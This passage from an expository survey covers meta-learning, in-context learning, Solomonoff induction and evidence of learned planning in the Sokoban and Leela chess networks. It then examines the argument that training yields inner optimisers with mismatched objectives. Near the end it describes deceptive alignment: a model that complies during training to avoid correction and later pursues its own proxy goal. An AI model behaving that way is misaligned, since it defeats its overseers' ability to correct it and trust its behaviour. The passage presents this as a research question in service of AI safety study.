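The LSTM's low scores have a simple explanation. The number of activations that survive from one example to the next limits what an inner learner can learn. In an LSTM this number is fixed by the size of the hidden layer. A transformer keeps keys and values for every token at every layer, so its memory grows with the length of the input. Kirsch and colleagues varied the memory of several architectures and found that it predicted performance much better than the number of weights did. (The bandit agents managed with small LSTMs, but a bandit player only needs a few counts per arm.)

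Outer training had difficulty finding the general solution. In one run the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau the network memorised small biases in the training data, and its loss on unseen tasks rose. The plateau was shorter with larger batches and longer with more tasks. With a limit of 50,000 steps, runs on too few tasks ended in memorisation, and runs on too many were still on the plateau when training stopped.

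The best remedy was to use one fixed relabelling for part of every batch. This gave the network something easy to memorise, and the plateau disappeared. The network still learned the general solution, even when most of the data had the fixed relabelling. Garg and colleagues' transformers had needed similar help to learn regression in 50 dimensions, so their training began with simpler inputs. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that natural data, including language, contains easy sub-tasks that help in the same way, but they don't test this.

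### When a transformer stops relying on its training tasks

Nobody can calculate what the best possible learner would predict on images, but this can be calculated for linear regression. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied the same transition there, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew M weight vectors from a normal distribution and trained a transformer on only those M tasks, with new inputs and noise each time. Then they tested it on new weight vectors from the same distribution.

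Two predictors are optimal under different assumptions. If the M training vectors are the only ones that exist, the best estimate is an average of them, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The researchers call this dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error). If any vector from the normal distribution is possible, the best estimate is ridge regression:

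ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs, y lists their labels and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose there is one dimension, the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and σ² is 0.25. A new task has w = 2, and its first example is (1, 2). The training tasks predict 1 and −1 for this example, with errors of 1 and 3, so their weights are in the ratio e⁻² to e⁻¹⁸, and dMMSE estimates w as almost exactly 1. Ridge regression gives 2/1.25 = 1.6. After four such examples, ridge regression gives 8/4.25, or about 1.88, while dMMSE still gives almost exactly 1, because its estimate is a weighted average of the training tasks and can't exceed 1 however much data it sees.

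Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that meta-training should lead to dMMSE, because that predictor has the lowest possible training loss. In eight dimensions, the transformer did learn to predict like dMMSE when trained on up to about 64 tasks, and it was nearly optimal on those tasks but poor on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, and they reached it with far fewer tasks than dMMSE needed to approximate it well.

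Raventós and colleagues located a threshold in the number of tasks by training on more data without adding tasks. More data eventually made the transformer more like dMMSE below 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but more like ridge regression above 2¹⁵ (32,768), even though dMMSE would have achieved a lower training loss. In the standard run with 32,768 tasks, each task appeared about 3,900 times, so the transformer had plenty of chances to learn each one. It also outperformed a version of dMMSE that blurred the training vectors by the best possible amount, so an imprecise memory of the tasks doesn't explain the result.

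The threshold rose slowly with the number of dimensions, to roughly 2¹⁵ tasks in 16 dimensions and 2¹⁶ in 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Penalising large weights also lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Below the threshold, small transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so testing them halfway through training would have revealed a more general learner than testing them at the end.

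The longest run, on the small transformer, took two million steps, and transformers above the threshold might still memorise their tasks if trained for longer. At every training length the researchers tried, though, the optimum of the training objective was a poor guide to what training had reached, and the transformer became general because it did not fully minimise its loss.

Later work separates the number of training tasks from how varied they are. Many similar tasks could produce a learner that handles only new tasks of the same narrow kind. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) finds that, as the tasks become more diverse, transformers trained on linear functions switch from such a specialised solution to one that covers the whole space of linear functions. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) constructs a weight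 vector with zero probability density in training and proves that the trained transformer's error on it is negligible. In this proof, the inputs keep their training distribution and the new task is still a linear function.

### Training on the output of random programs

The broadest possible set of tasks would include every pattern that a computer can generate. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor for this set in 1964. Solomonoff induction treats every program as a possible source of the data and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. It discards programs whose output disagrees with the sequence so far and uses the weights of the rest to calculate the probability of each next bit. If only two programs remain, a 5-bit one that continues with 0 and an 8-bit one that continues with 1, their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, and the probability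 of 0 is 8/9. If the method always predicts the more probable bit, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so it makes at most N mistakes when the true source is a program of N bits, however long the sequence. No computer can carry it out exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will run forever without output.

However, its starting weights are easy to sample from. If coin tosses choose the bits of a program for a universal Turing machine, the probability of getting a particular ℓ-bit program is 2^(−ℓ), which is also that program's weight. A network meta-trained on the machine's outputs should therefore approach Solomonoff induction, for the same reason that a network trained on many coins approaches a pair of counters.

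In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this with LSTMs, transformers and three other kinds of recurrent network. They wrote random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They trained each network for 500,000 steps to predict the next symbol.

They also proved that the frequencies in this kind of data converge to Solomonoff's probabilities as the number of samples and the limits on program length, running time and output length all grow. A network's predictions converge too if it can represent those probabilities and training finds the representation. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these two assumptions unrealistic and say that, given them, the conclusion follows "tautologically". So the theorem shows only that a network predicting with Solomonoff's probabilities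 would score well on this data.

Nobody can compute the ideal predictions, so the researchers compared each network's loss with an upper bound on the ideal loss. They calculated this bound from the length of the program that had produced each sequence. Every network had a loss below the bound, and the larger networks were further below it. But the bound is loose, since a much shorter program may produce the same output.

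A stricter test used sources in which the chance of each symbol depends on a variable number of preceding symbols. Context Tree Weighting is an exactly optimal predictor for these sources, and the largest transformer matched it after training on them. The transformer therefore learned to average over a large set of hypotheses, though that set is far smaller than the set of all programs.

The networks trained on random programs also did better than chance on tasks they had never seen. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the gain in the transformers' accuracy was small. One likely reason is that random programs rarely do anything people would recognise as a task. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a randomly sampled program could in principle play chess, but they would be extremely unlikely to sample one that does.

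In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to language models, which they consider among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far. They also report contrary evidence from Falck and others, who tested leading language models for a property that every Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. If such a predictor gives heads a probability of 60% and is then fed tosses simulated from its own predictions, its probability for heads, averaged over many such runs, should stay at 60%. The language models systematically violated this property. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, which finite models don't reach.

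That reply protects the theory but makes it less useful as a description of real models. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that good prediction is compatible with something like Solomonoff induction but isn't evidence that a model weighs programs by length, because any capable predictor will exploit statistical regularities.

### Parities in the prompt

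Gaussian elimination is a short program, so a learner that approximated Solomonoff induction well would soon predict parities correctly. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) meta-trained transformers directly on parities and several other classes of yes-or-no functions. Each prompt contained bit strings labelled by a newly drawn function. A conjunction, for example, might label a string 1 only if bits 2 and 7 are 1 and bit 6 is 0.

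| Functions | Bits | Strings in the prompt | Transformer's accuracy on the last string | Accuracy without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 28 | 70 | 100% | 70% |
| Three conjunctions joined by "or" | 28 | 100 | 95% | 56% |
| Parity of 2 bits | 10 | 140 | 54% | 51% |
| Parity of 3 bits | 20 | 140 | 49% | 50% |
| Parity of any subset | 20 | 140 | 51% | 49% |

The prompts contained more than enough examples to solve the task by elimination, and an ordinary network trained by gradient descent on the 2-bit parities reached perfect accuracy from 140 examples. LSTMs and three other architectures also failed on parities.

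Transformers of up to 16 layers may fail on subsets of 20 bits because they are too shallow to run elimination. With 2 bits out of 10, there are only 45 possible pairs, so a transformer with a few layers could test all of them in parallel against the examples. The transformer can almost certainly express the algorithm in this case, but outer training fails to find it. The cause may be similar to what makes a single parity hard to learn by gradient descent, which is that a half-built procedure predicts no better than guessing. Bhattamishra and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation open.

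In another experiment, each prompt began with a teaching sequence, a short set of examples that only one function in the class fits. For a parity of three bits, three strings are enough, each with a single 1 in one of the relevant positions. Transformers trained on such prompts reached perfect accuracy on sparse parities. They can therefore compute a parity when the examples make the relevant positions obvious, and their difficulty is in finding those positions from random examples.

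The same experiment shows that a learned algorithm can depend closely on the form of its training prompts. A transformer trained on conjunctions with teaching sequences did poorly on prompts without them. One trained without teaching sequences still worked when they were present, but couldn't take advantage of them. A third, trained on an equal mixture, learned both methods and used whichever suited the prompt.

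Bhattamishra and colleagues also looked for learning algorithms in models trained only on text. They froze the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and trained new input and output layers around it. The combined model learned, with almost perfect accuracy, to give each bit string the same label as its nearest neighbour among the earlier strings. Some attention heads looked up that neighbour's label. A frozen transformer with random weights did little better than chance, so most of the mechanism came from training on text. GPT-4 and two other language models from 2023, given the bit strings as plain text, matched or beat the nearest-neighbour method on functions of up to seven bits. There are 2¹²⁸ yes-or-no functions of seven bits, so the models could hardly have memorised the answers.

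### Outside the training distribution

Meta-training has produced learners that are general within a family of tasks. They can fit any linear function, learn any conjunction, or sort vectors of a fixed size into ten classes, and the family can extend well beyond the tasks used in training. Performance falls when a new problem differs in a way that training never varied, such as the scale of the inputs for Garg and colleagues' transformer or the presence of a teaching sequence. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments, transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did badly on sequences of 1,024, both on the variable-memory sources and on the algorithmic tasks. LSTMs did best on the longer sequences from the variable-memory sources. A program for elimination or ridge regression has no such limit, because nothing in it refers to a particular length.

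Failures can also occur inside the training distribution, on tasks that are rare there. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, compared an exact Bayesian predictor with one whose average loss over a whole sequence is higher by η bits. Averaged over tasks in their training proportions, the approximate predictor's total squared error exceeds the exact one's by at most η ln 2. For a single task with training probability w, the excess can be on the order of η/w. (Li and Teng used AI tools to draft the proofs, which they then checked.)

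Suppose a task makes up one millionth of the training distribution and always produces the same sequence of bits, with an opening that no other task shares. A network could predict well everywhere else but guess at random for the 10,000 bits after that opening. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, and this happens in one sequence in a million, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. This would barely change the score on a benchmark that averages over tasks, although the network has stopped learning on that task. Training on such tasks more often would help. If they made up 1% of the training data, the η/w term would be 1 instead of 10,000 for the same average shortfall. Li and Teng leave open what happens on sequences longer than those in training.

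No trained network can work on every task. For any network that predicts bits, we can write a program that runs the network and always outputs the bit it gave the lower probability. The network's favoured prediction is then wrong at every step, even though the sequence is computable and Solomonoff induction would make only finitely many mistakes on it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical survey, traces the underlying conflict to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, and argues that there is no universal learning method, Bayesian or otherwise. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg concluded in 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties.

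Putnam's argument also limits Li and Teng's result. Their bound would keep the total error finite on every computable sequence, which no computable predictor can achieve. So no real network stays within a finite total loss of full Solomonoff induction over infinite sequences, and the bound can apply to networks only if the sequences have limited length or the class of programs is narrower. The contrary sequence itself matters little in practice, because any program that generates it has to contain a copy of the network, and a program containing millions of weights would almost never turn up by chance.

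## Networks that plan: evidence of search in Sokoban and chess players

An inner optimiser has to search among options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The inner learners described so far could improve their predictions without searching. Researchers have looked for this kind of search in networks that play puzzles and board games, where good play often depends on working out later moves and hand-written programs show what a search for good moves looks like.

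### A Sokoban player without a built-in planner

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a single wrong push, such as into a corner, can make the level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. They used model-free reinforcement learning, so the network had neither a simulator of the game nor a built-in search procedure.

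The design is called DRC, for deep repeated ConvLSTM. Each layer has a separate set of activations for every square of the board. It updates a square's activations from those of that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. In the version researchers later studied most, three layers run three times before each move, and their activations carry over to the next move.

After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of new levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and I2A, an agent designed to simulate possible futures, solved 84%. On the hardest levels, a deeper DRC solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of computing. A conventional tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took ten hours.

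Guez and colleagues then made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps before their first move. The board didn't change during these steps, so the agents received no new information, but they solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An LSTM without the grid layout didn't improve. The researchers treated the agents' improvement as a sign of planning, though they defined planning by behaviour and left open what the network was computing.

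*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines why the extra steps helped, using a DRC with 1.29 million weights trained for the study. The agent could solve some levels only if it first stood still for six steps. On these levels, without the pause, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes. The pause gave the network time to work out a longer solution before it made a push it couldn't undo.

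The agent also sometimes delayed on its own by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to pause six times eliminated about 75% of the early ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained other agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, those agents replaced many of the circling steps with waiting.

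### Reading a plan from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained small models, called probes, on the activations of a DRC. For every square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of the four directions or "never".

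Bush and colleagues used linear probes. If g is the list of activations at a square, the probe has a list of weights w for each answer, computes the score w · g, and chooses the answer with the highest score. Suppose g is (3, 1), the weights for "right" are (1, 0), and those for "down" are (0, 2). The scores are 3 and 2, so the probe predicts "right". The actual probes read 32 activations per square and had only 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban level. The same kind of probe did much worse on the raw board than on the activations.

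Across the whole board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes for hard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Its overall F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 86.4 out of 100.

Bush and colleagues gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers by making the agent stand still for five steps, and the plans they read out became steadily better predictions of its later moves. They also tested the network every million steps early in training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra computation only once the probes could read its plans well.

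Researchers test whether the network uses the information a probe reads by editing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes. In the example with two activations, adding the weights for "down" to g gives (3, 3). The scores become 3 and 6, so the probe now predicts "down". If the network uses the same information, the agent should push the box down.

Bush and colleagues made such edits in levels with a short route and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it would normally avoid. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with the weights of untrained probes.

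| Edited plan | Weights used for the edit | Success in layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's route | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's route | Random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route | Random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These were simple levels designed for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect single moves in standard hard levels. Their edits to box directions had the intended effect 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if success with any of the three alternative directions counted. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into a position from which it could never reach a target. The researchers suggest that activations at other squares still conflicted with the edit.

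### How the network extends and revises a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation per square. In a channel for moving a box right, a high activation at a square means that a box there will go right. They identified 59 channels that store paths in this way. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the difference comes from the larger number of path channels, but doing the same to a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%.

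They could then work out from the weights how the network builds a path. In a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, the network starts a path at each end by activating "right" at square 1, where the box is, and at square 5, from which a push would reach the target. Some weights extend the first path forwards to square 2, and others extend the second backwards to square 4. Both then reach square 3, and the path is complete. Other weights let paths turn corners, but these weights are weaker, so paths go straight where they can. Programmers call this bidirectional search, and Bush and colleagues had already suspected it from the way the plans grew.

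Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The weights that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it. A path that runs into a wall therefore loses its last few steps, and another path can replace it. This is somewhat like backtracking in an ordinary search program, which returns to an earlier choice when it reaches a dead end.

If a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions inhibit one another at the square where the routes separate, and the strongest suppresses the rest. In one level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, then a slight difference between them grew until only one remained active. When the researchers removed the weights that let these two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active.

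The researchers also used their account to change what the network could do. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times larger. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random weights.

### Does the Sokoban player contain an inner optimiser?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They had failed to find several plans represented at once, or any representation of a plan's value. In 2025, after finding the competing routes, they wrote that the network shows that "agentic mesa-optimizers exist".

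There is good evidence that the network generates several options, since the researchers saw more than one route in its activations at the same time. These are mostly fragments of plans for particular boxes, but a search can work with partial plans. The network also compares them in a limited sense, because where two routes separate, it selects the one with the stronger activation. But the researchers didn't find a step that scores one complete plan against another.

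It is much less clear whether the network represents an objective. Some channels mark the targets, so it does represent where boxes should go. But the same activations both store the routes and determine which one is chosen. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these activations also work like a value function, which estimates how good an action is, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them. They acknowledge important differences. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, yet the activations don't reflect a path's length. The network favours shorter routes only because they usually connect a box to a target first, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

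The network has a separate output that estimates future reward, which the training algorithm uses. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably computes this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate is a result of the plan, and the network can't have used it to choose that plan.

Another reading is that the network has learned rules for spreading information about good routes. A program can find the way to an exit by writing 0 on the exit, 1 on the squares next to it, 2 on the squares next to those, and so on. A walker who always moves to a lower number will take a shortest route, although the program never lists or scores a complete route. The DRC's rules are less exact, but they also act locally and produce a usable path.

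This reading doesn't settle the question, because computer scientists call the numbering method breadth-first search. The two readings agree on most of what the network does and differ mainly over how explicit its options and objective must be. The DRC probably doesn't qualify if the objective has to be a distinct part of the network that scores plans, but it does if a preference built into the competition between paths is enough.

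It would help to know whether the goal can be changed while keeping the planner. One set of weights starts paths at the targets, and another extends them. If altering only the first set made the agent plan routes to other squares, the goal would be separable from the planner in a useful sense, even without an explicit score.

### Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

The other main case comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million weights that takes a single position and gives a probability for every legal move. Leela's engineers trained it to match the results of searches by an earlier version, but the training data did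 not include the steps of those searches.

The researchers wanted positions where a quick impression of the board wouldn't be enough. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning move. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because those were too easy. They also removed the ones that Leela itself got wrong, because it might not represent the correct continuation there. This left about 22,500 puzzles. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the first and third moves are Leela's and the second is the opponent's.

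The researchers mainly used activation patching. They made a small change to a position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered version into the original. If this made the correct move much less likely, those activations had held information that Leela's choice depended on.

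Leela has a separate token for each square of the board, so each square can be patched separately. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

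One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting that single connection to 0 reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads seem to work out the consequences of future moves. For example, some connect each square to the squares a knight could reach from it. Blocking such heads from using information about the piece on its third-move square reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

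Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the square where the third move would land, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in these positions. They didn't test whether Leela compares several possible lines of play, which is what they would call search.

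### How far ahead, and how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could still predict the seventh move, but with low accuracy, so it is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found was also important for these later moves.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles to see whether Leela represents alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made Leela choose the other, which suggests that it had prepared more than one option beforehand. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) also report in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that Leela reasons about moves in parallel, which they connect with the design of its final layers, where all the legal moves are scored together.

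However, Leela's look-ahead varied greatly with the type of position. Different heads mattered depending on whether successive moves landed on the same square, and some behaved differently when checkmate was near. This fits a collection of specialised tactical patterns at least as well as a general search procedure. A pattern such as "sacrifice the knight here, then give checkmate with the rook there" would include a future move without the network having to examine many continuations.

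### When Leela rejects a solution it has found

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead doesn't always determine Leela's choice. They applied Leela's final layers to the activations after each earlier layer to get move probabilities. In 8,648 hard puzzles, the probabilities from an intermediate layer favoured the correct move, but the final output was a different move. In 45.6% of these puzzles, the correct line ended in checkmate.

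The look-ahead itself seemed to work in these positions. Patching and removing connections had similar effects to those Jenner and colleagues had found, though somewhat smaller. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. But 87.3% of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela's later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to reduce its preference for avoiding threats, Leela solved 71.7% of them. The edit also made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved, but fewer than it newly solved.

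This result bears directly on whether Leela optimises an objective. Besides its move probabilities, the network has a second output that predicts who will win. In 97.0% of these puzzles, that output gave Leela a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. A program that compared moves by these predictions would have made the right choice. So Leela has something close to an explicit objective, but its move probabilities don't follow from maximising it. Look-ahead appears to be one influence on the choice among several. (The full engine, which does compare positions with an external search, recovers the correct moves if it has enough time.)

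Leela therefore meets the definition less clearly than the Sokoban player does. There is some evidence that it generates alternatives, and it has to rank moves to produce its output, but nobody has shown that it ranks them by judging the resulting positions against an objective represented in the network.

### Conditions that favoured planning

Both tasks strongly reward planning, which is one of the conditions said to favour inner optimisers. A Sokoban agent that pushes a box without considering the rest of the level will often make it unsolvable. The evidence from Leela comes from about 2.5% of the original puzzles, which the researchers chose because look-ahead was likely to help. In ordinary positions, Leela may rely much more on simple patterns.

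Both networks also suited their tasks because each square of the board has its own activations, so a network can store a planned move at the square where it will happen. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM without this layout solved only 74% of the Sokoban levels. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in one that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

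The two networks have 1.29 million and 109 million weights, while language models often have billions. Their small size makes them easier to analyse in detail but limits what we can learn from them about larger systems. Their goals also concern only the board. Even if the Sokoban player counts as an inner optimiser, it plans only where to push boxes and has no representation of the people who train it or of anything it could gain by deceiving them.

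## From universality to inner optimisers: the argument examined

Researchers can explain much of how the Sokoban player plans, yet it remains unclear whether it contains an inner optimiser. For most trained models nobody has evidence nearly as good, so people who worry about inner optimisers often argue from more general facts. An argument that starts from universality needs four claims:

1. A network can express an inner optimiser.
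2. Outer training can reach one.
3. Training favours inner optimisers over other solutions that perform equally well.
4. The inner optimiser's objective may differ from the loss or reward used in training.

Each claim assumes the ones before it, so the probability that all four are true is the product of their probabilities. If someone gives them probabilities of 95%, 50%, 20% and 50%, in order, the product is 4.75%. Proving the first claim would raise it only to 5%.

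### What the theorems add

The theorems support the claim about expression, though some support it better than others. Whether a network contains an inner optimiser depends on its internal structure, so a theorem that guarantees only matching predictions, such as Finn and Levine's, doesn't show that anything in the network searches. Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network is stronger support, because it carries out the steps of whatever program it simulates, and that program can be a search.

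The theorems help to show that training can reach an inner optimiser, but only in cases where something other than gradient descent supplies the algorithm. In Abbe and Sandon's theorem, the designer writes it into the starting weights, and Goel and colleagues' procedure finds it by restarting with random weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's proof that a single attention layer learns to perform a gradient step through training is better evidence, as is the Sokoban player, if either the layer or the player counts as an optimiser.

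The theorems don't support the claim that training favours inner optimisers, because they apply equally to harmless algorithms. Liu, Andoni and Hsu found that even a wide transformer with random attention weights is universal. The theorems also don't determine which objective an inner optimiser would have. A network that can run a search for one computable objective can run the same search for another if it is large enough, so its architecture allows the objective to match the training objective or differ from it.

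Universality does undermine the view that inner optimisers are impossible, though experiments have probably changed more minds on this point. One writer had argued online that gradient descent, unlike evolution, would have extreme difficulty building an optimisation algorithm inside a network. The writer withdrew the argument after learning that trained transformers seem to run something like gradient descent, but added that this sounded much less dangerous than an all-purpose planner.

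### When training should favour an inner optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues offer a theory of when inner optimisers should arise. They start with the diversity of the task and measure optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining options, so ten bits pick out one option in 1,024. Training can spend its bits on tuning the model's response to each situation, or on building a search procedure that the model then runs in every situation. Let P be the bits that training supplies, N the number of situations, each needing a completely different response, and f(x) the cost of building a procedure that contributes x bits whenever it runs. Each situation then receives

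(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this largest.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a procedure uses 500 of them but adds 10 bits in every situation. With ten situations, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, while building the procedure gives each 50 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone gives each one 1 bit, while building the procedure gives each 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. Building the procedure gives more bits per situation when there are more than 50 situations.

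Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications. One is the assumption that situations have nothing in common. If a few rules of thumb cover most situations, tuning achieves much more than the formula allows. They also suggest that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela's network solves difficult puzzles without its search program, and it looks ahead, but nobody has shown that it works through a tree of positions.

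Their second argument is about compression. Describing the route through one long maze might take 10,000 turns, while a program that finds a route through any maze can be short. If training is biased towards short descriptions, it might produce a general maze solver even when the training data contain only one maze. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) objects that we don't really know what kinds of program gradient descent selects in realistic settings, and that search is much less likely than people commonly believe. Short programs also need not search. Two examples are Gaussian elimination and predicting coin flips with two counters and a formula.

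Hubinger and colleagues add that training a model to predict people may make inner optimisers more likely. People often act as optimisers, so a model that can reason about them may be able to reuse the same machinery for its own optimisation. This could apply to any model trained on text that people wrote. Training many separate systems on narrow tasks should make inner optimisers less likely.

The remaining conditions concern the training method and the network:

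- **Reachability.** Gradient descent moves in small steps, so partial versions of the optimiser must already improve performance, or nearly so. An attention layer that takes one gradient step reduces the error on a regression problem, and another layer reduces it further. Half of an elimination procedure predicts parities no better than guessing.
- **Model capacity**, also called algorithmic range. The more algorithms training can find within an architecture, the more likely it is that one of them is an optimiser. A tabular model, which learns a separate output for every input, can never be one.
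- **Inductive bias**, the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data. A bias towards short descriptions should favour inner optimisers. A penalty on running time should disfavour them, because it rewards training for working out rules of thumb in advance.
- **Memory.** A network that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to complete a search.
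- **Built-in search.** If engineers supply a search procedure, the network gains less from learning its own.

A universality theorem addresses capacity and, if it covers recurrent networks, part of the condition on memory. Even for capacity, it applies only loosely, because Hubinger and colleagues mean the algorithms that training can find, while the theorems cover those that weights can express. The constructions also count against the compression argument. Finn and Levine's network sets aside a place for every pair of input cells, and a network that large would not force training to find a compact policy.

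Weight sharing is an exception. Hubinger and colleagues list it among the constraints that push towards simplicity, and they compare this pressure to the way DNA indirectly specifies a brain, using far less information than the brain contains. In Goel and colleagues' network, a fixed set of shared weights likewise determines what trillions of units compute. Their proof shows that such a network can hold a general program, but random restarts select the program, so the proof doesn't test whether weight sharing would make gradient descent favour one.

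### Why the objective might differ

Training selects a model by its outputs and has no direct access to the model's objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends on the lamp. A model that tries to press the button as often as possible and a model that tries to keep the lamp lit behave identically there. If someone disconnected the lamp, the first would keep pressing and the second would have no reason to. The ten-second delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but selection on behaviour can't use that information to tell the two models apart.

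They also give reasons to expect models to learn proxies, objectives that correlate with the intended one during training. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people want food and company and dislike pain. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances twenty years later. Caring about pain directly takes much less computation and is simpler to specify. A model may also learn to pursue a proxy before it can represent how that proxy relates to the training objective.

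More capacity makes an inner optimiser more likely, but it also allows the optimiser to represent the intended objective more accurately. So even capacity, the condition that universality addresses most directly, doesn't clearly increase the danger.

On Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger described deceptive alignment, which he considers a particularly pernicious kind of mismatch. A model pursues a proxy but understands that training selects for something else. It does what training rewards so that training won't alter its objective, then returns to the proxy once nobody can correct it. Such a model would need to know about its own training and plan past the end of it. The networks in the regression and Sokoban experiments have no way to represent any of this.

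### Inner search and inner control

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thinks the word "optimiser" covers two different things. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he describes a selection process as one that can try many options and learn how good each one is, where only the final choice has consequences. Gradient descent is an example. A control process gets a single path through the world, and every action along it has consequences. A heat-seeking missile, for example, adjusts its course from sensor readings, perhaps by a fixed formula, and can reach its target without evaluating other routes.

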